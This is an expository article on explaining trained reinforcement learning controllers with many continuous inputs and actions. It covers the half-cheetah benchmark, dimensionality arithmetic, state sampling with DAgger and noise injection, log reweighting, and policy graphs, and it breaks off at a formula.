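# Explaining trained reinforcement learning policies with many continuous inputs and actions

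## What a continuous controller is and why explaining it is hard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes its surroundings, acts on them, and receives a number, the reward, that measures how well it is doing. A training algorithm adjusts the agent's behaviour to maximise the total reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns the agent's observations into actions. In most current work the policy is a neural network, a long chain of simple arithmetic whose coefficients come from training and mean nothing to a human reader. Explainable reinforcement learning is the study of how to make such policies understandable to people.

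Many methods for explaining reinforcement learning policies were developed on games, where the player picks from a short list of moves. A robot controller instead takes in a set of measurements, such as angles, speeds and pressures, and outputs a set of commands, each of which can take any value in a range. Methods that go through the possible situations and moves one at a time don't work well here, because there is either no list to go through or one that is far too long.

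### The half-cheetah

A standard test problem for such controllers is the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot confined to a vertical plane, with a torso, one front leg and one back leg. *Half Cheetah*, a documentation page for Gymnasium, a widely used library of test environments, lists the controller's inputs and outputs. The state, meaning the numbers that the agent observes at one time step, has 17 entries. Eight describe the posture: the height and pitch of the body, and the angles of the thigh, shin and foot of each leg. The other nine are the body's forward, vertical and pitching velocities and the angular velocities of the six leg joints. The action has six entries, one torque per leg joint, each between −1 and 1.

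A step lasts 0.05 seconds and an episode runs for 1,000 steps, or 50 seconds of simulated time. The reward at each step is the forward speed minus an effort penalty of 0.1 times the sum of the squared torques. The return is the sum of these rewards over the episode.

In *Uncovering Latent Phase Structures and Branching Logic in Locomotion Policies*, Yasui, Matsuki and Sato (2026) trained a policy for this robot that averaged a return of about 9,668 over five episodes. That is 9.67 per step, and since the effort penalty is at most 0.6 per step, the robot must have been running at about ten metres per second. The policy's network has two hidden layers of 256 units each and roughly 72,000 coefficients, which is tiny by the standards of modern AI but still too many for a person to understand the policy by reading them.

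One more quantity comes up constantly in explanations. The Q-function gives the return to expect if the agent takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy from there on. It allows comparisons between actions: if the Q-value of a hard push is 9,000 and that of a gentle one is 8,950, the hard push is worth 50 more. Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025), in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual definition:

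$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a) \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, Q^{\pi}(s',a')$$

Here s is the state, a the action, R the immediate reward, and P the probability of arriving in the next state s′. The policy π gives the probability of the next action a′, and the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The two sums run over every possible next state and action. They are ordinary sums for a board game, but for the half-cheetah they become integrals over 17 state dimensions and six action dimensions, which nobody can write out term by term.

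A single Q-value is still easy to compute. In a deterministic simulator, one can put the robot in the state, apply the action for one step, let the policy take over, and add up the rewards. This becomes difficult when an explanation needs many Q-values.

### One action or the whole behaviour

There are two broad ways to get a policy that people can understand. One is to train something readable from the start, such as a short set of rules. The other, post-hoc explanation, is to analyse a working policy from outside without changing it. *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* (2026) uses "explainability" in this second sense, for the analysis of a trained policy treated as a black box. In high-speed flow control, the inputs are typically a few pressure or force readings from a wall in fast-moving air. Because the whole control loop can run in simulation, an analyst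 can blank out one sensor or hold an actuator still and watch how the policy and the flow respond.

Explanations of single decisions are usually called local, and explanations of the whole policy are called global. For example, someone watching the half-cheetah in mid-stride might ask why the front foot's torque is strongly negative at that instant. A good local explanation would name a few measurements, perhaps that the body is low and pitching forward. Someone else might ask how the robot runs. A global explanation would have to describe the whole stride, what varies from one stride to the next, and what triggers the variation.

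Neither can replace the other. Baier, Keane and colleagues point out in *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* that scoring the inputs behind one action does not show how the action serves the agent's long-term objective, or how the agent would deal with its consequences. Post-hoc surrogates, which are simpler models that imitate a policy, usually have the same limitation. *ORCAID* (2026) describes them as emphasising the link between individual states and actions and leaving out long-term behaviour.

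An explanation can cover a single action, the whole policy, or a short sequence of actions in between, such as one stride or one stumble. For a robot, the short sequence is arguably the most natural thing to explain, but researchers have mostly neglected it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 176 works that explain policies, 90 that explain single actions and only 13 that explain sequences. Saulières suspects that this imbalance comes from research on classifiers, programs that sort pictures or documents into categories. A classifier has single decisions and an overall rule, but no sequences of actions to explain.

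### The arithmetic of size

Suppose an analyst divides the range of each of the half-cheetah's 17 measurements into ten bins, so that its states can be listed like positions in a board game. The bins are coarse, since a joint that swings through 90 degrees gets bins nine degrees wide. Even so, there are 10¹⁷ cells, and a computer that examined a million per second would need about 3,200 years to check them all. Dividing each of the six torques the same way gives 10⁶ actions, so a table with one Q-value for every combination of cell and action would have 10²³ entries. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the general rule that K bins in each of d action dimensions make K to the power d actions, a second "curse of dimensionality" in addition to the familiar one for states.

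Explanation methods also consider subsets of the inputs. The body's pitch may affect a torque only in combination with another input, such as the height, so removing the pitch alone is not enough to measure its contribution. The thorough approach is to test the pitch with every possible selection of the other inputs and average the results, as a Shapley value does. Seventeen inputs have 2¹⁷, or 131,072, subsets.

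The least intuitive effect is that states have few close neighbours, which is a problem for the many methods that explain a decision by looking at nearby states. Suppose the states were spread evenly over the 17-dimensional space, and the analyst wanted a cube-shaped neighbourhood that held 1% of them. A cube that covers a fraction ℓ of each axis holds a fraction ℓ¹⁷ of the points, so ℓ has to be the 17th root of 0.01, which is 0.76. The cube would therefore cover 76% of the range of every angle and every speed, and could contain almost any posture. A smaller cube that covered a tenth of each axis would hold only one point in 10¹⁷, so it would be empty in any realistic log of the robot's behaviour.

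The half-cheetah falls between a smaller and a larger problem. In the smaller one, which *ORCAID* uses, the controller observes the position and velocity of a car in a valley and sets one number, the car's acceleration, to rock it up a hill. The larger one is Gymnasium's *Humanoid*, a simulated human body with 348 observed numbers and 17 torques.

| | Car in a valley | Half-cheetah | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
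| Numbers in the state | 2 | 17 | 348 |
| Numbers in the action | 1 | 6 | 17 |
| State cells, ten bins per number | 100 | 10¹⁷ | 10³⁴⁸ |
| Actions, ten bins per number | 10 | 10⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
| Subsets of the inputs | 4 | 131,072 | about 6 × 10¹⁰⁴ |
| Side of a cube holding 1% of evenly spread points | 10% of each axis | 76% | 99% |
| Scores linking each input to each output, per step | 2 | 102 | 5,916 |

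The half-cheetah is a small problem by current standards. *Scalable Exploration for High-Dimensional Continuous Control via Value-Guided Flow* (2026) uses the human musculoskeletal system, which has more than 600 muscles, as its motivating example. Even if each muscle could only be on or off, there would be about 10¹⁸⁰ possible actions.

These large numbers don't prevent anyone from training or running such a policy. The network computes six torques from 17 numbers in one pass, without enumerating the alternatives. Explanation is harder than control in this respect because it requires comparisons. An analyst has to say what the policy would have done in other states, what other actions would have led to, or what would have changed without a certain input, and each of these comparisons involves a very large number of possible cases.

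### Where explanation methods break

Continuous states most directly rule out any method that visits every state, such as a complete lookup table or a graph with a node for each situation and an arrow for each transition. Davoodi and Komeili (2021), in *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, built such a graph for a simulated two-legged walker. Since no two continuous states are exactly alike, they merged each state into an existing node if it lay within a fixed radius, and opened a new node otherwise. About 600,000 recorded interactions produced some 150,000 nodes, so on average only four interactions fell into each. A larger radius would have given fewer nodes but, as they note, it also merges states that differ in important ways. If the radius is too small, runs hardly ever share a node, and every state of a run that ended in a fall appears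 certain to lead to one, because the graph has no recorded path that avoids it.

Actions raise a similar problem. In a game, "why did you go left?" leads naturally to "why not right?" A torque has infinitely many alternatives, so a policy cannot assign a separate probability to each, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes. Many of these alternatives are also too close to the chosen action to be worth asking about, such as a torque of 0.43 instead of 0.42 on the back thigh. Searching for the best alternative in one half-cheetah state by running a full episode for each of the million binned actions would require simulating a billion steps.

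A network with 17 inputs has 131,072 subsets of inputs. A computer can run a small network that many times in moments, but one run per subset is not enough, because the network needs a value for every input. The usual practice is to fill in the missing inputs many times with values from other states and average the results. With 1,000 fillings per subset, explaining a single state takes 131 million runs. Explaining the return instead of the torque takes at least one episode per subset. On a physical robot with 50-second episodes, one such explanation would take at least 76 days.

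Filling the gaps creates a subtler difficulty. If we take a moment when the half-cheetah is in the air with its legs stretched out, and replace only the body height with a value from a moment when it is crouching on the ground, the 17 numbers describe a robot whose feet are below the floor. No such state occurred in training, but the network will still return six torques. Those torques are part of the function the network computes, but they don't describe anything the robot will ever do, so an explanation that relies on them may attribute to an input an influence it never has in practice. States that the policy would rarely or never reach by itself are called off-distribution states. Evenly spaced grids have the same problem, since most of the 10¹⁷ cells combine postures and speeds that cannot occur together.

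The six torques also act jointly. Suppose the body stays level only when the torques on two joints cancel, so that 0.5 with −0.5 and −0.5 with 0.5 both work, but 0.5 with 0.5 tips the robot over. Whether 0.5 is a good torque for one joint then depends on the torque at the other. An explanation that treats each output separately cannot express this dependence, and it can also mislead. For example, a surrogate that averages the two good solutions would recommend zero torque for both joints, which keeps the body level but provides no push. Listing the combined effects would not solve the problem either, because six torques form 57 groups of two or more, including 15 pairs. In practice, even careful studies explain each output separately. Yasui and colleagues, for example, fitted a separate additive model to each torque.

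The short time step also makes explanation hard. A half-cheetah step is a twentieth of a second, and one step's reward is about a thousandth of the return. Davoodi and Komeili argue that individual actions often have too little effect to be worth explaining, and that the sequence is what matters. Yasui and colleagues took 5,000 half-cheetah states from five episodes and grouped them by similarity, choosing the number of groups that made the next group easiest to predict from the present one. The ten resulting groups follow one another in a fixed order. The robot is airborne, lands on the front leg, draws up the back leg, leans back and takes off again. Nearly every state passes to a different group at the next step, so one stride lasts about six steps, or about ten when the robot adds an extra bounce. An explanation of one step therefore covers between a sixth and a tenth of a stride.

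Explaining every step produces too much to read. Seventeen inputs and six outputs make 102 scores per step and 102,000 per episode. Baier and colleagues observe that plans have the same problem, since conveying hundreds or thousands of actions to a person is not trivial even when the solution is just a list of them. Averaging the scores over an episode brings the number back down to 102, but it can hide an input that matters only briefly. In the policy that Yasui and colleagues studied, the rate at which the body pitches becomes influential mainly in one airborne phase, where the robot either goes straight into the next stride or takes the extra bounce. That phase makes up 546 of the 5,000 states. An input that scored 1 there and 0 everywhere else would average 0.11, low enough for a reader to pass over. This calculation supports the claim that an episode-wide analysis would miss the effect,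 though Yasui and colleagues did not run one to confirm it.

### What comes from continuity and what from dimension

Most of these difficulties have little to do with continuity, although people often describe them all as the problem of "continuous" control. The car in the valley is easy to deal with even though its state and action are continuous. Splitting its two inputs and its action into ten bins each gives 100 cells and ten actions, so a table of every Q-value has 1,000 entries. If ten levels of acceleration are too coarse, 100 levels leave an error of at most half a percent of the range, and the table is still small. The two inputs have only four subsets, so a person can try them all by hand.

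A machine whose only inputs are 17 on/off switches has 131,072 possible states and the same number of input subsets. With 348 switches, both numbers are again too large to enumerate. The difficulty here comes from the number of inputs, which is the exponent in the number of states. Continuity only affects the base, which is two for a switch and 10 or 100 for a measurement cut into bins.

Continuity itself creates two difficulties. States never repeat exactly, so any method that counts visits needs a rule for when two states are the same. Actions also have no natural alternatives, so answering a "why not" question requires a rule for when two actions are different enough to compare. Someone has to choose a threshold for each rule, and the explanation may change with that choice, but with one or two dimensions an analyst can try several thresholds and see whether it does. Having many dimensions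 makes the tables large, the subsets numerous and the neighbourhoods empty, and it accounts for most of the length of explanations. Coupling needs at least two action numbers and grows with each further one. Impossible combinations of inputs arise wherever inputs depend on each other, and more inputs give more ways to break that dependence. Single steps are short because the controller acts often, which is separate from both continuity and dimension. A controller with one switch that it could flip 20 times a second would have the same problem.

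Designers of training algorithms have long used the distinction. *RN-D* (2026) replaces the continuous output with bins, but it bins each action number separately and treats the choices as independent given the state. With ten bins, the network for the half-cheetah then needs 60 outputs, whereas a full list of combinations would need a million. *StaQ* (2025), an algorithm for discrete actions, describes the same method as a way to handle continuous actions. It also describes a cruder method that keeps only the zero action and the actions that drive a single joint at full strength in either direction, which gives 2d + 1 actions for d joints, or 13 for the half-cheetah.

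In an explanation, sixty bins are enough to describe what the policy does in a given state, because all six choices depend on the same 17 numbers and are coordinated through them, but they are not enough to show what the actions achieve. The physics combines the torques, so the Q-value of a combined action is generally not the sum of six separate values, and the independence assumption does not change that. People can read a list of 13 extreme actions, but for a robot that runs by moving several joints at once, none of the 13 may be a realistic alternative.

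### Visited states fill little of the space

Yasui and colleagues got a recognisable stride from 5,000 states of a half-cheetah policy, even though the count of 10¹⁷ cells suggests that explaining such a policy is infeasible. This was possible because a running robot visits only a small part of its state space. Its joints move together, its speed depends on its stride, and each state follows from the last, so the 17 numbers have far fewer than 17 ways to vary independently.

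The intrinsic dimension of the recorded states is the number of independent directions in which they actually vary. The standard estimator finds each state's nearest and second-nearest neighbours and divides the second distance by the first. If the data fill d dimensions with locally even density, the share of states for which this ratio is at most μ is 1 − μ⁻ᵈ, and fitting this formula to the observed ratios gives d. The second neighbour is typically twice as far away as the first in one dimension but only 4% farther in 17, because nearly all points in a high-dimensional space are about equally far away.

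*Geometric Analysis of Neural Regression Collapse via Intrinsic Dimension* (Dong, Adhikari and colleagues, 2025) reports such estimates for records of skilled behaviour on several simulated robots. The intrinsic dimension is 6.58 for the half-cheetah, which has 17 state numbers, and 7.83 for Ant, a four-legged robot with 111. For a version of the cheetah task whose input is a stack of camera images, 63,504 numbers in all, it is 8.96. A large number of inputs therefore doesn't prove that the set of states is complicated.

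Some theory supports this. *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2025) proves that the states such policies reach around a starting point lie close to a surface of at most 2d + 1 dimensions, where d is the number of action numbers, regardless of how many numbers describe the state. Intuitively, the robot can move only in directions that its actions and momentum allow, and a trained network uses only some of those. For the half-cheetah the bound is 13. The proof covers short stretches of time, an environment without randomness, and networks with one extremely wide hidden layer, so it does not strictly apply to the policies that people use. The paper also includes a small test on a system with one control and between three and ten state numbers, in which a suitable sequence of controls can reach any state. The states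 that 1,000 random network policies reached still had a dimension of at most three.

*On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023), an earlier version of the work, gave a tighter bound of d + 1, which would be seven for the half-cheetah. Measurements that Dong and colleagues made for another purpose fit the looser bound of 2d + 1 better. The values for all five of their robots with ordinary sensor readings are below 2d + 1, but those for three (Swimmer, Reacher and Hopper) are somewhat above d + 1.

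If the half-cheetah's states vary in about 6.6 directions, a computer can handle a grid with ten bins per direction, because it has roughly four million cells instead of 10¹⁷. This gives sampling, grouping and imitation a chance of working, since they need to be accurate only in the states the policy visits.

The lower dimension only partly solves the problem, because a neighbourhood that holds 1% of evenly spread points in 6.58 dimensions still covers half the range in each direction, which is not very local. The dimension of the actions is hardly lower than their number, since Dong and colleagues estimate an intrinsic dimension of 5.27 for the half-cheetah's six torques. All 17 inputs may also still be needed, because the surface of visited states may curve through all 17 directions, just as a coiled wire is one-dimensional but it takes three coordinates to locate a point on it. The surface's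 low dimension makes sampling workable, but it also makes it easier for an altered input to leave the surface and describe a physically impossible robot.

A sample of visited states also contains mostly ordinary moments. In the graph that Davoodi and Komeili built for their walker, about 900 of the 150,000 nodes (0.6%) were risky, meaning that the robot had fallen there or had no recorded way to avoid falling. These data came from training, when a robot falls more often than it does afterwards. Someone studying why a finished controller occasionally fails could therefore record it for a long time and get almost nothing but successful strides.

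## Choosing the states on which to question the policy

Most post-hoc explanations of a policy start from a table with one row per state, listing the numbers the agent observed and the action the policy chose. The network can quickly compute an action for any state, so the hard part is deciding which states to include. A surrogate fitted to the table, or a score averaged over it, describes the policy in those states and may be wrong about others.

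### Grids and uniform samples

A grid works for the car in the valley but not for the half-cheetah, where it would have 10¹⁷ cells. Uniform random sampling lets the analyst stop after any number of points, but almost none of the points would be useful. The half-cheetah's intrinsic dimension is about 6.6, so suppose that seven of its 17 numbers vary freely and each of the other ten stays within a tenth of its range. A random point then has one chance in 10¹⁰ of resembling a state the robot reaches, and a sample of a million points would almost certainly contain no such point. A surrogate fitted to that sample would use its few rules to describe states the robot never reaches.

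The same should hold for other robots, since Tiwari and colleagues also measured a low dimension for the states visited in four simulated control tasks. *ORCAID*, a method that replaces a policy with a small set of rules, does not sample states at random because doing so "scales poorly with dimension".

### States the policy visits

The alternative is to run the policy and record the states it visits. Every recorded state is physically possible, and common situations appear as often as they do in practice. This is the right sample for describing what the policy normally does.

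It works less well for fitting a surrogate that has to control the robot itself. The surrogate's torques differ slightly from the original ones, so the robot ends up in a slightly different state. The table may have no rows near that state, so the next torque is likely to be further off. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage:

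$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

Here J is the total cost of an episode of T steps, where each step has a cost between 0 and 1. The original policy is π*, the surrogate is π̂, and ε is the probability that they choose different actions in a state the original policy visits.

The bound grows with the square of the episode length because the surrogate may never recover from a mistake. Suppose it makes a mistake once in 10,000 steps and an episode has 1,000 steps. If each mistake spoiled only its own step, an episode would contain 0.1 bad steps on average. If the first mistake also spoils every later step, the average is about 48, and the bound is 100. Doubling the episode length roughly quadruples the average, because the surrogate has twice as many chances to make a mistake and the first mistake spoils about twice as many steps.

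This bound assumes that the policy chooses from a list of actions, so the surrogate can match it exactly. A surrogate that outputs torques almost never does, so ε is close to 1 and the bound is useless. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that continuous actions can be worse than discrete ones. In some systems the imitator's error grows exponentially with the length of the episode, even if the system damps out disturbances by itself and both policies are smooth and deterministic. This happens because the recorded runs can fit two systems equally well, and a correction that stabilises one destabilises the other. If a deviation grows by 5% per step, an error of 0.001 becomes 0.13 after 100 steps and 17 after 200.

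These are worst cases constructed for the proof, so a given robot may not behave this way. The theorem also covers only smooth imitators and a few noisy variants, not rule sets that switch abruptly. But Simchowitz and colleagues prove a companion result for systems that may be unstable without control, and it applies to every imitator that learns only from the expert's runs. The solution is to collect other data, which is much easier when the expert is a network than when it is a human driver, because the network can label any state with very little computation.

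### DAgger

DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, is the method that Ross and colleagues proposed for this problem. In its simplest form it works as follows:

1. Run the original policy and record the states and its actions.
2. Fit a surrogate to the recorded pairs.
3. Let the surrogate control the robot and record the states it reaches.
4. Compute the original policy's action in each of those states. Add these pairs to the table and discard the surrogate's own actions.
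5. Fit a new surrogate to the whole table.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5, and keep the surrogate that performs best in validation.

The fourth step is what limits the build-up of errors. If the surrogate lets the half-cheetah lean too far back, the table gains states in which the robot leans too far back, together with the torques the original policy would use to recover. For a suitable loss and enough rounds, the bound becomes

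$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\varepsilon_N + O(1)$$

The new quantity u is the most damage a single wrong action can do if the original policy takes over right afterwards. If the original policy recovers within a few steps, u is small and the total damage grows in proportion to the episode length. With u = 5 and the same error rate of one in 10,000, the middle term is 0.5, compared with 100 before. If one wrong action can make the robot fall and not get up again, u is about as large as T, and the total damage again grows with the square of the episode length.

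The error rate ε_N is also harder to keep low than ε, because it covers all the states that the successive surrogates reached. A short list of rules now has to fit both ordinary strides and many kinds of stumble. The proof also requires a strongly convex loss, roughly one with a single lowest point that a fitting procedure can reliably find. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses DAgger to turn network policies into decision trees, but notes that trees don't meet this condition, so DAgger has no guarantee for them.

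The original DAgger experiments show why more data of the same kind doesn't help. In a kart-racing game, Ross and colleagues trained a linear controller to turn 1,425 colour values into one continuous steering command, with a human driver as the expert. Extra laps by the human brought no improvement, since they were all alike and never included a recovery from the edge of the track. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off altogether after 15 rounds of about 1,000 data points each. In a Super Mario game, the expert always jumped well before an obstacle, so a controller trained only on the expert's runs often got stuck against one. DAgger's later rounds included those situations, and the controller learned to get out of them.

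### Noise on the actions

DAgger's early surrogates are bad and can fill the table with useless states. In the Mario game, pure DAgger collected many states in which the character was stuck in the same place. Ross and colleagues therefore tried letting the expert choose some of the actions, with a probability that halved each round. The average distance per stage rose slightly, from 2,980 to 3,030. For a humanoid robot, a bad surrogate may produce mostly falls.

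Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, studied a simpler approach that never runs the surrogate during data collection. The original policy controls the robot, but the experimenter adds random noise to each action before the robot executes it and records the action without the noise in the table. The noise repeatedly pushes the robot off course, so the table includes the actions the policy takes to bring it back. With enough noise, this approach worked about as well as the iterative methods on the half-cheetah. On the humanoid it was reliable, while DAgger sometimes did worse because of its poor early runs.

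The labels have to be free of noise, or the surrogate will learn from wrong actions. Some of the runs also have to be free of noise, because noisy runs drift away from the normal path. The robot's dynamics are nonlinear, so pushes in opposite directions don't cancel out. Zhang and colleagues prove that, in some cases, a surrogate trained only on noisy runs keeps an error that no amount of data can remove.

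The noise doesn't have to reach every part of the state space. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that plain imitation avoids the exponential growth if the expert's data are spread out enough, but a trained controller's states are concentrated near a thin surface. Zhang and colleagues found that a weaker condition is enough, because noisy actions spread the states in the same directions in which small errors grow. The extra data therefore collects where it is most needed. Their proof assumes that the original policy recovers from small disturbances and that the surrogate has no jumps, so it doesn't cover decision trees.

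### ORCAID's clusters and noisy states

*ORCAID* combines several of these ideas. It runs the policy, records the states, and scales each continuous input to between 0 and 1. It then groups the states with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into k clusters and represents each by its average, the centroid. To make a new state, it picks a centroid uniformly at random and adds Gaussian noise to the continuous inputs. Finally, it queries the original policy for the action in that state.

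A policy passes through some regions, such as the area around the starting position, far more often than others, and clustering keeps those regions from dominating the fit. Noise helps limit drift by giving the surrogate examples slightly off the usual path. Inputs that can only be 0 or 1, such as whether a leg touches the ground, get no noise because a value of 0.1 would mean nothing. Fresh queries to the policy guard against wrong labels, because a centroid is an average of several states, moved further by the noise, and has no recorded action.

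*ORCAID* describes a standard deviation of 0.15 as enough for good results, but only five of its nine tasks use that value. The settings change a great deal with the size of the problem:

| | Car in a valley | Pendulum | Hopper (one-legged robot) | Half-cheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the state | 2 | 3 | 11 | 17 |
| Recorded steps | 1,000 | 20,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Clusters | 4 | 15 | 400 | 6,000 |
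| New states | 1,000 | 5,000 | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| New states per cluster | 250 | 333 | 50 | 7 |
| Standard deviation of the noise | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

For the car, four centroids and strong noise fill much of the state space, so the result is close to a uniform sample. For the half-cheetah, each of the 6,000 centroids gets about seven new states very close to it, so the result is close to the visited states with the repetition removed. The noise is probably weaker for the half-cheetah because it changes each input independently. Shifting 17 inputs by 0.15 each moves a state by about 0.62 in a space whose sides have length 1, which could easily place a foot below the floor. Noise on the actions avoids this problem because the simulator then computes a physically possible next state.

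The paper tested these choices on the pendulum and on a simulated swimming robot. It measured the return ratio, which is the surrogate's return divided by the original policy's. With only five clusters, the ratio fell from 92% to 68% on the pendulum and from 90% to 70% on the swimmer. Cutting the number of new states to 1,000 on the pendulum and 5,000 on the swimmer had a similar effect. Reducing the noise to 0.05 lowered the ratio by only one or two percentage points, but the paper included no test without noise, so how much the noise contributes remains unclear.

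*ORCAID* also runs a version of DAgger on top of this sample. Leaving DAgger out made no difference on the pendulum but lowered the swimmer's ratio from 90% to 72%. This version keeps a state only if the squared distance between the surrogate's action and the original policy's action exceeds half the action range. For torques between −1 and 1, the threshold is 1. An error of 0.4 on all six of the half-cheetah's joints gives a squared distance of 0.96, so the table would not include such a state. The filter keeps the table small, but it could miss moderate errors that occur at every step.

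States collected with DAgger or by adding noise are useful for training a surrogate, but they are often outside the distribution of states that the original policy visits. Any average meant to show which inputs matter in normal operation should therefore include only states the original policy visited.

### Working from a log

Without a simulator, the analyst has to rely on recorded data. A log of the policy under study already contains the right states for describing its normal behaviour. If the log comes from an earlier version of the policy or from another controller, the analyst can still run the network on each logged state to get the action the policy would take, but the mix of states will differ from the one the policy would encounter.

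The usual correction is to weight each logged step by how much more likely its action is under the policy of interest. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, use this form:

$$\mathcal{L} \approx \mathbb{E}_{(s_t,a_t)\sim\text{log}}\left[\frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_t(a_t \mid s_t)}\,\ell(s_t)\right]$$

Here π is the policy of interest, π_t is the policy in control at step t, and ℓ is the explanation's error in that state. In a small code-breaking game with discrete actions, the weights reduced the error, but fresh data from the final policy worked better.

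Weighting each state by the ratio for a single step doesn't, on average, make any state count for more or less. If we average the ratio over all the actions the old policy might have taken in a given state, we get exactly 1, as long as the old policy could have taken every action the new one would. To correct the mix of states, the analyst has to multiply the ratios of all the actions that led to the state, or estimate directly how often each policy visits it. The improvement in the game may come from limited data, which seldom includes the rare large weights that should balance the many small ones.

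With many action dimensions, even single-step ratios become unstable. Suppose both policies add Gaussian noise of the same size to each torque, and their average torques differ by half a standard deviation in every joint. The ratio for the whole action is the product of the ratios for the joints. Its average is 1, but the average of its square is e^(0.25d) for d joints, so a few steps get very large weights and most get tiny ones. The effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted steps that would be as informative, is roughly

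$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2} \approx n\,e^{-0.25\,d}$$

where w is the weight of a step and n is the number of steps in the log. A log of 10,000 steps is then worth about 7,800 steps for one torque, 2,200 for the half-cheetah's six, and 140 for the humanoid's 17. Correcting for a six-step stride of the half-cheetah means multiplying 36 ratios, and 10,000 logged strides are worth about one. If the policy is deterministic, as many finished controllers are, the method fails completely, because a logged torque almost never equals the policy's own and its weight is zero.

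Weights also can't supply states that are missing from the log. Beechey and Şimşek point out that the correction depends on whether the log contains the states the policy visits, and that logs cover high-dimensional continuous spaces only sparsely. The analyst can check this by recording a few short runs of the current policy and measuring the distance from each state to the nearest one in the log. If those distances are much larger than is usual between neighbours within the log, the log doesn't support the explanation in those states. If the analyst can't record such runs, they can at least report the effective sample size and the range of situations the log covers.

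### Signs of a bad sample

A low average error is weak evidence that the sample was good. On a double pendulum, which needs constant balancing, *ORCAID* and a competing rule learner called Cubist had the same mean squared error on test states, 0.012. *ORCAID* earned 103% of the original policy's return and Cubist earned 69%. The gap shows that the average hid errors that mattered, but it doesn't prove that the sample was at fault, because both methods used the same sampling settings.

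Bastani and colleagues constructed an example in which the average is misleading. One surrogate disagrees with the original policy on only a handful of steps, however long the episode, and earns nothing. Another disagrees on a fixed share of all steps and earns almost the full return. The first surrogate fails because it errs in a critical state, where one bad action forfeits all later reward. They therefore draw a state for training more often when the Q-function gives a large gap between its best and worst actions. This gap is easy to compute for a short list of actions, but with six torques, finding the worst action is itself a search problem.

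Errors in rare states barely affect the average error. If a surrogate has a squared error of 0.01 in ordinary states and 0.5 in the 0.6% of states where the robot is about to fall, the average is 0.013. The error is therefore worth reporting separately for each cluster or phase of the stride, and for the worst 1% of states.

If the surrogate's error is small in new states that the original policy visits but much larger in states the surrogate reaches by itself, the sample probably lacks examples of recovery. The kart and Mario experiments showed two more symptoms: extra runs of the expert brought no improvement, and the controller kept getting stuck in a situation the expert never entered.

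## Grouping states and actions into a few readable categories

A sample of visited states is a table with thousands of rows, too many to read as a description of what a controller does. Abstraction sorts the rows into a few named groups, such as "airborne" or "landing on the front leg". The analyst chooses readable features, uses them to form the groups, counts how often each group follows every other, and gives each group a label and a typical action. The result is a policy graph, with one node per group and arrows showing the probabilities of moving between groups.

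### A pendulum in five groups

One example is a rod that swings from a motorised hinge. The policy has to bring the rod upright and keep it there, but the motor has only a quarter of the torque needed to hold the rod horizontal, so the rod must swing back and forth to build up speed. The policy observes the rod's angle and speed and outputs a torque between −1 (full strength anticlockwise) and 1 (full strength clockwise). A sensible policy pushes in the direction of motion until the rod is fast enough to reach the top, lets it coast the rest of the way, and then balances it with small corrections.

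Two readable features are the rod's height (below the hinge, above it, or within 30 degrees of upright) and its direction of motion. They give five groups if we ignore the direction near the top. An invented but physically plausible run of 100 steps, starting with the rod hanging down, could look like this:

| Group | Steps | Average torque | Next group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, clockwise | 28 | 1 | Low anticlockwise or high clockwise, equally often |
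| Low, anticlockwise | 27 | −1 | Low clockwise or high anticlockwise, equally often |
| High, clockwise | 5 | 1 | High anticlockwise |
| High, anticlockwise | 10 | −0.5 | Low anticlockwise or upright, equally often |
| Upright | 30 | 0 | None, the rod stays up |

A reader can follow the strategy from this table. The motor pushes with the motion, and the swings get higher until the rod reaches the top.

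If we drop the direction of motion, only three groups remain: low, high and upright. In the low group, where the rod hangs down, the motor pushes at full strength on practically every step, but pushes in opposite directions cancel. The average torque is therefore 0.02, which makes it look as if the motor does almost nothing.

Five groups are still slightly too few. The "high, anticlockwise" group contains five steps in which the rod falls back after a failed attempt, with the motor at full strength, and five in which it coasts to the top with the motor off. The group's average torque is −0.5, which the policy never uses there. The graph also shows a route from "low, anticlockwise" to "high, anticlockwise" and back, which is impossible because a rod that has risen can't get back down in the same direction without going over the top. Splitting the "high, anticlockwise" group into rising and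 falling gives six groups and removes both errors. Splitting the low groups by speed would only add nodes, since the policy pushes equally hard at nearly every speed.

### Forming the groups automatically

Choosing features by hand works for a pendulum, and some causal models of policies also rely on features that an expert chose. Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed an automatic method that builds what they call Abstract Policy Graphs. It needs a deterministic policy, a log of transitions, and the value function, which gives the expected return from each state. It first sorts the logged states by the action the policy takes. Within each set, it then looks for the yes-or-no feature that makes the most difference to the value, using the score

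$$I_f(c) = (q_{f0} - q_{f1})\sqrt{p_{f0}\,p_{f1}}$$

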